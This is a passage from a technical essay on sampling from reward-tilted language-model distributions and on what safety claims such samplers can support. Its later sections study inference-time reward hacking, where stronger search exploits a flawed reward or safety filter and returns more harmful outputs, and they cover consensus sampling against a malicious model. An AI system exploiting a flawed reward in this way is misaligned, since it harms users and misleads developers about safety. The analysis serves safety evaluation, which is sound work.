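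They also found a way to test a sampler on real text against a known answer. In their prompt-switching task, the base distribution is a language model given one prompt, and the target is the same model given another. The target is therefore the base tilted with λ = 1 and reward log p′(x) − log p(x), where p is the model under the first prompt and p′ is the model under the second. The normalising constant is 1, the exact value of any unfinished response is a ratio of two known probabilities, and exact samples take no more computation than ordinary generation. Sampling error rose with the next-step ratio when the values were exact, and it rose with the error in the values when the base model already matched the target.

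A designer could test parallel tempering on the same task by comparing its output with exact samples. Success would show that the program works on that pair of prompts, but not that it finds the modes of a different reward.

Golowich and colleagues found that 32 particles gave higher accuracy than best-of-32 on most of the MATH500 mathematics problems. However, accuracy was often higher when the estimated error in the partial distributions was larger.

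### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning trains a new model q towards the tilted distribution. We can then draw exact samples from q and compute q(x) for any text x. The training loss is KL(q ‖ π) − log Z, the same one described earlier for the power distribution. We compute it by averaging log q(x) − log p(x) − λ r(x) over samples from q.

Because log Z is unknown, the loss may not reveal a missing mode. The earlier model that never writes B but otherwise matches the target's proportions reaches a loss of −0.70. The minimum is −1.61, but someone who doesn't know log Z has no reason to expect a loss below −0.70.

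The loss also has almost no gradient towards B. If such a model instead gives B a small probability b, the slope of the loss with respect to the log-odds of B is −0.0073 at b = 0.001 and −0.000014 at b = 10⁻⁶. At b = 10⁻⁶, only about one in 16,000 batches of 64 samples contains a B response, so nearly every training update has no information about B. A designer would also see a flat loss and a small gradient at the true optimum.

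Two 2025 studies cited by Talwar and colleagues give evidence that reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers narrows language models in practice. Yang Yue and colleagues found that training improved accuracy but reduced diversity, which they measured by whether any of k answers was correct. Andre He and colleagues found that GRPO, a common training algorithm, mainly raises the probability of sequences that the base model already ranks highly.

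A loss of diversity doesn't prove that training missed the target, because the target may be narrow too. Two kinds of answer with the same reward keep the same relative odds as in the base model at every tilt strength, so a 19-to-1 preference stays 19 to 1. If one kind scores half a point more and λ = 20, the tilt multiplies its odds relative to the other by about 22,000. In Talwar and colleagues' experiments, the chance that at least one of k answers was correct fell as α increased, as expected from a sharper target. But at α = 1.5 and large k, it was higher than the base model's.

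Explicit probabilities allow a better test than watching the loss. If q equals π, then log q(x) − log p(x) − λ r(x) has the same value, −log Z, for every response. In the example with b = 10⁻⁶, this quantity is −0.70 for ordinary answers and for A, so the model's own samples all give the same value. It is −14.9 for a B response, so one such response from a person or another model is enough to expose the failure.

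Zhao and colleagues recommend measuring the KL divergence in both directions for a similar reason. KL(q ‖ π) is an average over samples from the trained model and is only 0.9 here. KL(π ‖ q) is 7.6, but measuring it requires samples from the target, because it averages over those instead.

### Random walks that can backtrack

The token-by-token generator described in the first section commits to each token and so accumulates errors in the estimated value V̂. Rohatgi and colleagues' algorithm, VGB, can also delete tokens. It walks on a tree whose nodes are partial responses and whose leaves are complete ones. At each step it stays where it is with probability 1/2. Otherwise it moves from s to a neighbour, choosing in proportion to these weights:

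- p(v | s) V̂(s v) for adding the token v
- V̂(s) for deleting the last token.

Multiplying both weights by p(s) gives the link between s and s v the weight p(s v) V̂(s v) in either direction, so the walk is reversible and visits each node in proportion to the total weight of its links. A complete response x has only one link, to its parent. If the program uses the exact tilt at the leaves, that link has weight p(x) exp(λ r(x)). The walk therefore visits the leaves in the right proportions even when V̂ is wrong higher in the tree, and those errors affect only its speed.

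The speed guarantee assumes that for every partial response

1/(1 + ε) ≤ V̂/V ≤ 1 + ε.

Under this condition, Rohatgi and colleagues prove that, given that the walk ends at a leaf, the output's distribution is within total variation distance δ of the target after on the order of H²(1 + ε)⁴ log(1/δ) steps, ignoring further logarithmic factors. The walk ends at a leaf with probability at least 1/(8(1 + ε)H), and the program reruns it otherwise. The running time is polynomial in the response length, unlike that of rejection sampling, and the guarantee doesn't require ε to shrink as responses get longer.

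Checking the assumption would require the true value of every unfinished response. In the staged example, suppose the designer estimates the value of a good opening by writing 20 endings. With probability 0.36, all 20 miss B, and the estimate is 55 instead of 201. The walk still has the correct target, but the factor (1 + ε)⁴ in the bound becomes about 180, and the designer can't tell this from the 20 endings.

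Rohatgi and colleagues also prove a weaker guarantee for values that are accurate only on average under the target, using of order H⁵ steps. Except for a set of responses with total target probability δ, the sampler produces each response with at least δ/(48H(1 + ε)²) times its target probability. For H = 16, ε = 1 and δ = 0.1, this lower bound is about 1/31,000 of the target probability, so the sampler may produce a mode far less often than the target would.

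Their experiments stop the walk at the first leaf it reaches to save time. They acknowledge that this can bias the output, and the bias can be large. Suppose the estimated value is 1 for both kinds of opening in the staged example. The full walk eventually returns a good opening 80 per cent of the time, which is the correct rate. The first leaf has a good opening only 4 per cent of the time, because the walk usually finishes an ordinary answer before it tries a good opening.

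Even with this shortcut, VGB had a lower KL divergence from the target than token-by-token generation on the three-letter task with trained values, and its advantage grew with length. When a small Qwen model wrote test cases for Python functions, the error in the distribution of test-case lengths was 70 for VGB and 92 for token-by-token generation. The errors for data types were too close to tell the two methods apart.

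### When tempering is the better choice

Rejection sampling should be the first choice when there is enough compute for it, because its samples need no further check. If accurate values for unfinished responses are available, sequential Monte Carlo and backtracking can use them directly. Parallel tempering is more attractive when only complete responses can be scored meaningfully, the base model reaches every important mode often enough, and a chain run at the full reward tilt gets stuck in one mode.

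Replica exchange also suits users who want many varied samples or who may want to continue a run. *CREPE* (He, Jeha and colleagues, 2026) lists diversity after an initial settling period, continued refinement and early stopping as its advantages over sequential Monte Carlo for diffusion models. A sequential Monte Carlo population that has lost its early variety can't recover it by running longer, whereas a replica can still rewrite its opening. In He and colleagues' text experiments, sequential Monte Carlo was better for a single answer and replica exchange for a large set.

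A Markov chain can also start from another method's output and improve it, because a step that leaves the target invariant never increases the total variation distance to the target. In the A-and-B example, best-of-907 is 0.196 from the target. Starting from its output, 100 steps of whole-response redraws restore the balance between ordinary answers and A and reduce the distance to 0.004.

This works because best-of-907 already gives B the right share. Best-of-200 gives B 18 per cent, and the distance is still 0.35 after the same 100 steps. The chain quickly corrects errors in the relative shares of groups it moves between easily, but barely corrects the others. Tempering can extend the correction to groups separated by a barrier. But a ladder's guarantee covers the joint distribution of all the rungs, so poor starting responses on the hot rungs can temporarily make a good cold rung worse.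 The designer can avoid this by letting the hot rungs settle before allowing swaps.

A fine-tuned model q can also supply the proposals. Suppose q gives B probability 0.1 and splits the rest equally between A and ordinary answers. A chain that proposes whole responses from q, with the Metropolis–Hastings correction for q(x), gets within 0.01 of the target in about 25 steps, while the bound for base-model proposals is 2,750. If q gives B almost no probability, the chain can be far slower than one that proposes from the base model.

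Proposing from an equal mixture of q and the base model limits that risk. The acceptance rule uses the mixture's probability, p(x)/2 + q(x)/2, which is never less than half of p(x). The bound is about 50 steps for the good q and at most about 5,500 for any q. But the designer can stop after 50 steps with a guarantee only if they already know that q covers B.

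## What happens to a safety claim if the target is assumed and not reached?

If a sampler hasn't reached its target distribution, its outputs can contain many harmful responses even when the target gives them almost no probability. To apply a safety claim about the target to the outputs, a developer needs to know how far the output distribution is from the target. For rare harms, even a small total variation distance can still be larger than the rate of harm the claim allows.

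### The missing premise

Let H be the set of harmful responses, π the target distribution, and q the distribution of the response that the program returns after a fixed number of steps. The outputs are rarely harmful only if q gives H little probability. It isn't enough that π does and that the sampler has the right target, because having the right target only means that a chain already distributed as π stays that way. Theodoropoulos and colleagues, for instance, prove that their ladder preserves the power distribution, but their proof doesn't describe the response that a short run returns.

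The argument needs a third premise about distance. If the total variation distance between q and π is at most d, then

π(H) − d ≤ q(H) ≤ π(H) + d.

If the target is harmful 5 per cent of the time and d = 0.01, the outputs are harmful between 4 and 6 per cent of the time.

If the target gives a harmful output one time in a million, a program within the same d of it can give one a hundredth of the time. Suppose a program returns an exact draw from the target 99 per cent of the time and a harmful response otherwise. Its distance from the target is just under 0.01, but it produces harmful responses about 10,000 times as often. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) estimates the number of failures in deployment by multiplying the failure probability by the number of queries. By this method, ten million queries would produce about 10 harmful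 responses from the target and about 100,000 from this program.

With a proven convergence rate, guaranteeing a much smaller distance from the target takes relatively few extra steps. In the A-and-B example with whole-response redraws, the bound reaches 0.01 after about 2,750 steps and one in a million after about 8,230. Measuring such a small distance is much harder, because the average gap between two-sided estimates of log Z would have to be below 4 × 10⁻¹².

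### Bounding the ratio

A stronger guarantee limits the ratio of output probability q(x) to target probability π(x). If q(x) ≤ C π(x) for every response x, then q(H) ≤ C π(H) for every set H of responses. With C = 2, a harm that has probability one in a million under the target has probability at most two in a million in the output.

Mangoubi and Vishnoi (2021), in *Sampling from Log-Concave Distributions with Infinity-Distance Guarantees*, study a two-sided version of this guarantee, which limits the largest absolute value of log(q(x)/π(x)). They need it for differential privacy, where total variation bounds are too weak. In one of their examples, the target is uniform on the interval from 0 to 1, and a distribution about 0.1 away from it in total variation can put probability 0.1 on a region whose target probability is 4.5 in a million.

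They also convert a sufficiently small total variation error into a ratio bound by moving each sample a short random distance. The method requires a log-concave target on a convex region and an initial error that is exponentially small in the dimension. Text has no comparable short move, since changing one word can make a safe instruction dangerous.

For text, a weaker ratio bound follows from invariance alone. Suppose the starting distribution q₀ satisfies q₀(x) ≤ C π(x) everywhere. After one step that leaves π invariant, the probability of y is

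Σ q₀(x) K(x, y) ≤ C Σ π(x) K(x, y) = C π(y), with the sums over all x.

The bound therefore holds after any number of steps, whether or not the chain mixes. If the chain starts with a draw from the base model, C is the largest value of p(x)/π(x), which equals Z exp(−λ r_min), where r_min is the lowest possible reward. In the A-and-B example, C is 5.00. For a ladder, the constant in the bound is the product of the constants for all the rungs, which is about 11 for the five-rung ladder.

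Unfortunately, for the responses with the lowest reward, which matter most here, C π(x) is exactly p(x), so the bound only guarantees that they are no more common than under the base model. In the first section's example with a soft safety penalty, the bound limits the worst response to a probability of 60 per cent, although its probability under the target is 14 per cent. For a power distribution, C is extremely large because some responses have almost no probability under the base model.

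Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, 2025) get a ratio guarantee by changing the target. They assume that at least s of k models are safe, without knowing which. In each round, their algorithm picks one of the k models at random and draws a response y from it. It accepts y with probability equal to the average of the s smallest probabilities that the models give y, divided by the average of all k. After R rejections, it abstains.

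For any set of harmful responses, the output's risk is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models. With two safe models out of three, each giving a harmful response one time in a million, and R = 10, the risk is at most one in 100,000 even if the third model is malicious.

Safety here depends on the models agreeing. If the average of the two smallest probabilities the models give each response, summed over all responses, is 0.3, the algorithm abstains about 3 per cent of the time; if the sum is 0.01, it abstains about 90 per cent of the time. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that even harmless language models may overlap very little. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) describes the method as not robust or practical enough for deployment and proposes a modified version. The algorithm also needs each model's probability for a finished response, which nobody can compute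 for the output of a long Markov chain.

### Bounding rare failures by direct testing

By running the deployed sampler many times from scratch, a developer can bound its failure rate without assuming anything about mixing. If the failure rate is f, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent runs is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for f gives the upper limit when no failures are seen, which is about 3/n with 95 per cent confidence and is known as the rule of three.

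*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies this rule to public safety benchmarks. If a model has no failures in 520 prompts, the upper limit on its failure rate is 0.57 per cent. For the largest suite reviewed, with 2,100 prompts, the limit is 0.14 per cent. A model that fails on one prompt in a thousand has a 73 per cent chance of passing all 313 prompts of another suite.

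Putting an upper limit of one in a million on the failure rate takes about three million runs without a failure. At 83,000 tokens per run, the lowest total that Theodoropoulos and colleagues report for tempering, this requires about 250 billion tokens. Direct draws from a small model take far less compute. Dorman and colleagues took 4.2 million from their story model, which puts an upper limit of about 0.7 in a million on the probability of any event that never appeared. Successive states of one chain can't replace independent runs, and the limit covers only failures that the judge detects.

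Importance sampling can reduce the number of draws needed. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) alters a model's internal activations so that it produces more harmful text, then weights each response by its probability under the original model relative to the altered one. This method can estimate a failure probability near one in 10,000 from 500 samples. It could also help estimate π(H), because π is the base model reweighted by a known factor and Z. It can't directly estimate the failure rate of a short tempering run, because computing the weights would require the run's output probabilities.

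### Two ways to be wrong about B

We first suppose that B, which has about 60 per cent of the target probability in the A-and-B example, is a harmful response that the reward wrongly scores highly. We assign true scores of 0.5 to ordinary answers, 1 to A and 0 to B. This table follows a single chain at λ = 1 that starts from an ordinary answer and redraws the whole response at each step.

| Steps | Probability that the output is B | Average true score |
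|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.50 |
| 50 | 4.8% | 0.68 |
| 200 | 17.0% | 0.63 |
| 1,000 | 48.5% | 0.39 |
| 5,000 | 59.6% | 0.31 |

A short run looks much safer than the target. If a developer tests 20 runs of 50 steps each, there is a 37 per cent chance that none returns B. If the product later uses 1,000 steps, almost half of its outputs are harmful. The harmful share rises because the chain gets closer to the target, and its distance from it falls from 0.55 to 0.11.

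Now suppose that a user asks about combining two medicines, and only response B warns of a dangerous interaction. A response drawn from the target omits the warning 40 per cent of the time, but one from a 200-step run omits it 83 per cent of the time. A developer who calculates the risk from the target therefore understates it by about half. The difference of 43 percentage points equals the total variation distance, so it is the largest difference that the distance allows.

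The direction of the error therefore depends on whether the sampler misses good or bad responses, and the usual convergence checks don't measure this.

### A better sampler exploits a flawed reward more fully

The first premise, that the target is safe, needs its own evidence. The derivative of the average true score with respect to λ equals the covariance between the true score and the reward under the tilted distribution. Once higher-reward responses tend to have lower true scores, increasing λ therefore lowers the average true score. When B is harmful and sampling is exact, the average rises from 0.51 at λ = 0 to 0.54 near λ = 0.53, then falls to 0.31 at λ = 1.

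*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* calls the best setting before such a decline the hacking threshold. It states that, for any bounded true reward, the average true reward has at most one turning point as the tilt increases. This is right if the true reward rises and then falls as the measured reward increases, but not in general. If we add a fourth group to the example, with base probability 10⁻⁷, reward 12 and true score 1, the average falls below 0.1 near λ = 1.5 and then rises to 0.94 at λ = 3. Finding the threshold also requires some measurements of the true reward.

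Best-of-N has no mixing error, so it tests reward error separately. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, drew up to 512 responses per problem from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and chose among them with a learned reward model. They also trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical responses. They used this network's prediction error as a penalty because it is large for unusual responses. Each cell in the table gives the best accuracy at any N, followed by the accuracy at N = 512.

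| Selection rule | Grade-school mathematics | Competition mathematics | BigBench-Hard reasoning tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 79.3 → 71.5 | 11.5 → 8.5 | 17.3 → 1.7 |
| Reward minus penalty | 82.6 → 81.1 | 12.3 → 10.1 | 18.5 → 11.0 |
| Penalty only | 81.3 → 80.3 | 13.6 → 11.9 | 22.9 → 22.1 |

With the reward alone, the extra search eventually made results worse on all three benchmarks. The penalty reduced this harm, although Yu and colleagues trained it only on grade-school problems. In a tilted distribution, subtracting such a penalty from r would change the target, which no improvement to the swaps or the ladder could do.

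A safety filter can fail in a similar way. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, tested a pipeline that discards the responses a safety model rejects and returns the highest-reward response that remains. They sampled up to 256 responses to each of 714 adversarial prompts and used a separate classifier to judge harm. The share of returned responses judged unsafe rose from 9.1 per cent with one sample per prompt to 13.4 per cent with 256.

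Replacing only the reward model reversed the trend, and the unsafe share fell to 6.8 per cent at N = 256. At that N, cases where no safe response passed the filter accounted for 1.6 percentage points with either reward model. Cases where safe and unsafe responses both passed and the unsafe one scored higher accounted for 11.7 points with the first reward model and 5.3 with the second. So the filter's error rate alone doesn't determine how safe the output will be.

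Wachi and colleagues also bound how much any later selection can amplify a filter's errors. Let κ be the unsafe share of the responses that pass the filter, and let C₂ be the average ratio of output probability to filtered base probability, taken over outputs. The unsafe share of the output then differs from κ by at most

√((C₂ − 1) κ (1 − κ)).

If the filter passes everything in the A-and-B example and B is harmful, κ = 0.001 and C₂ is 358 for the exact target. The bound allows an unsafe share of 59.8 per cent, and the true share is 59.6 per cent. A weaker tilt reduces C₂ and so the possible amplification, but it can't remove unsafe responses that the filter has passed. Staying close to the filtered distribution isn't always safer. With the second reward model, Wachi and colleagues' regularised method returned unsafe responses 8.7 per cent of the time, against 6.8 per cent for plain selection.

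### Is it enough to test the outputs?

One could reply that convergence doesn't matter if the outputs are good, since a developer can test a sampler with a fixed number of steps like any other generator. In the example with B harmful, 50 steps at λ = 1 give an average true score of 0.68, better than exact sampling at any λ. Talwar and colleagues support this view for power sampling, where some samplers seem to have avoided collapsing into very short answers because they missed the target.

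This argument works well for a product with fixed settings and harms common enough to measure. Direct tests then support a claim about the outputs, and the developer needn't mention the target. But the evidence applies only to the configuration that the developer tested. A converged sampler's output distribution depends only on the base model, the reward and the tilt strength. An unconverged sampler's distribution also depends on its starting response, run length, block size and ladder, so another laboratory needs these details too to reproduce it.

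A service might also shorten runs when demand is high or lengthen them when hardware gets cheaper, and in the example a longer run makes a fairly safe sampler dangerous. The developer can fix the number of steps and repeat the safety tests whenever that number changes, but for a failure rate of one in a million, each repetition takes three million runs. If stopping early is what keeps the outputs safe, run length should be treated as a safety control and not only as a speed setting.

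### What to report before calling outputs draws from the target

A developer who wants to make this claim should report the evidence in the following order, because each item relies on the ones before it.

1. **The target and its own risk.** State the base model, its generation settings and maximum length, the reward and λ. Estimate how often the target is harmful, using a judge other than the reward, and explain how the estimate accounts for responses that sampling may have missed.
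2. **Invariance.** Prove that every move leaves the target unchanged, and test the actual code on a model small enough to list every response. The test should include starting from exact target samples and checking that their distribution stays the same.
3. **The full procedure.** Give the starting responses, ladder, run length and rule for choosing the output. The output rung has to be fixed in advance.
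4. **Attempts to show that the sampler hasn't mixed.** Compare separate ladders started from different kinds of response, including harmful and careful ones written by people. Track harm as well as reward, and report the runs that disagreed.
5. **Comparisons with exact samples.** Use prompts or weaker tilts for which rejection sampling is affordable, and say how these cases differ from the ones in deployment.
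6. **A bound on the remaining error.** Give a total variation bound well below the harm rate in the claim, or a ratio bound, and list its assumptions.
7. **Direct tests of the outputs.** Report the number of independent runs, the number of failures, the upper limit on the failure rate and the judge's known errors. Repeat the tests with runs several times longer, in case the target is worse than the short runs suggest.

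Without the sixth item, the developer can say that the program is designed to approach the target and can report how many failures occurred in how many runs. In that case, the low probability of harm under the target is not evidence about rare failures in the outputs.
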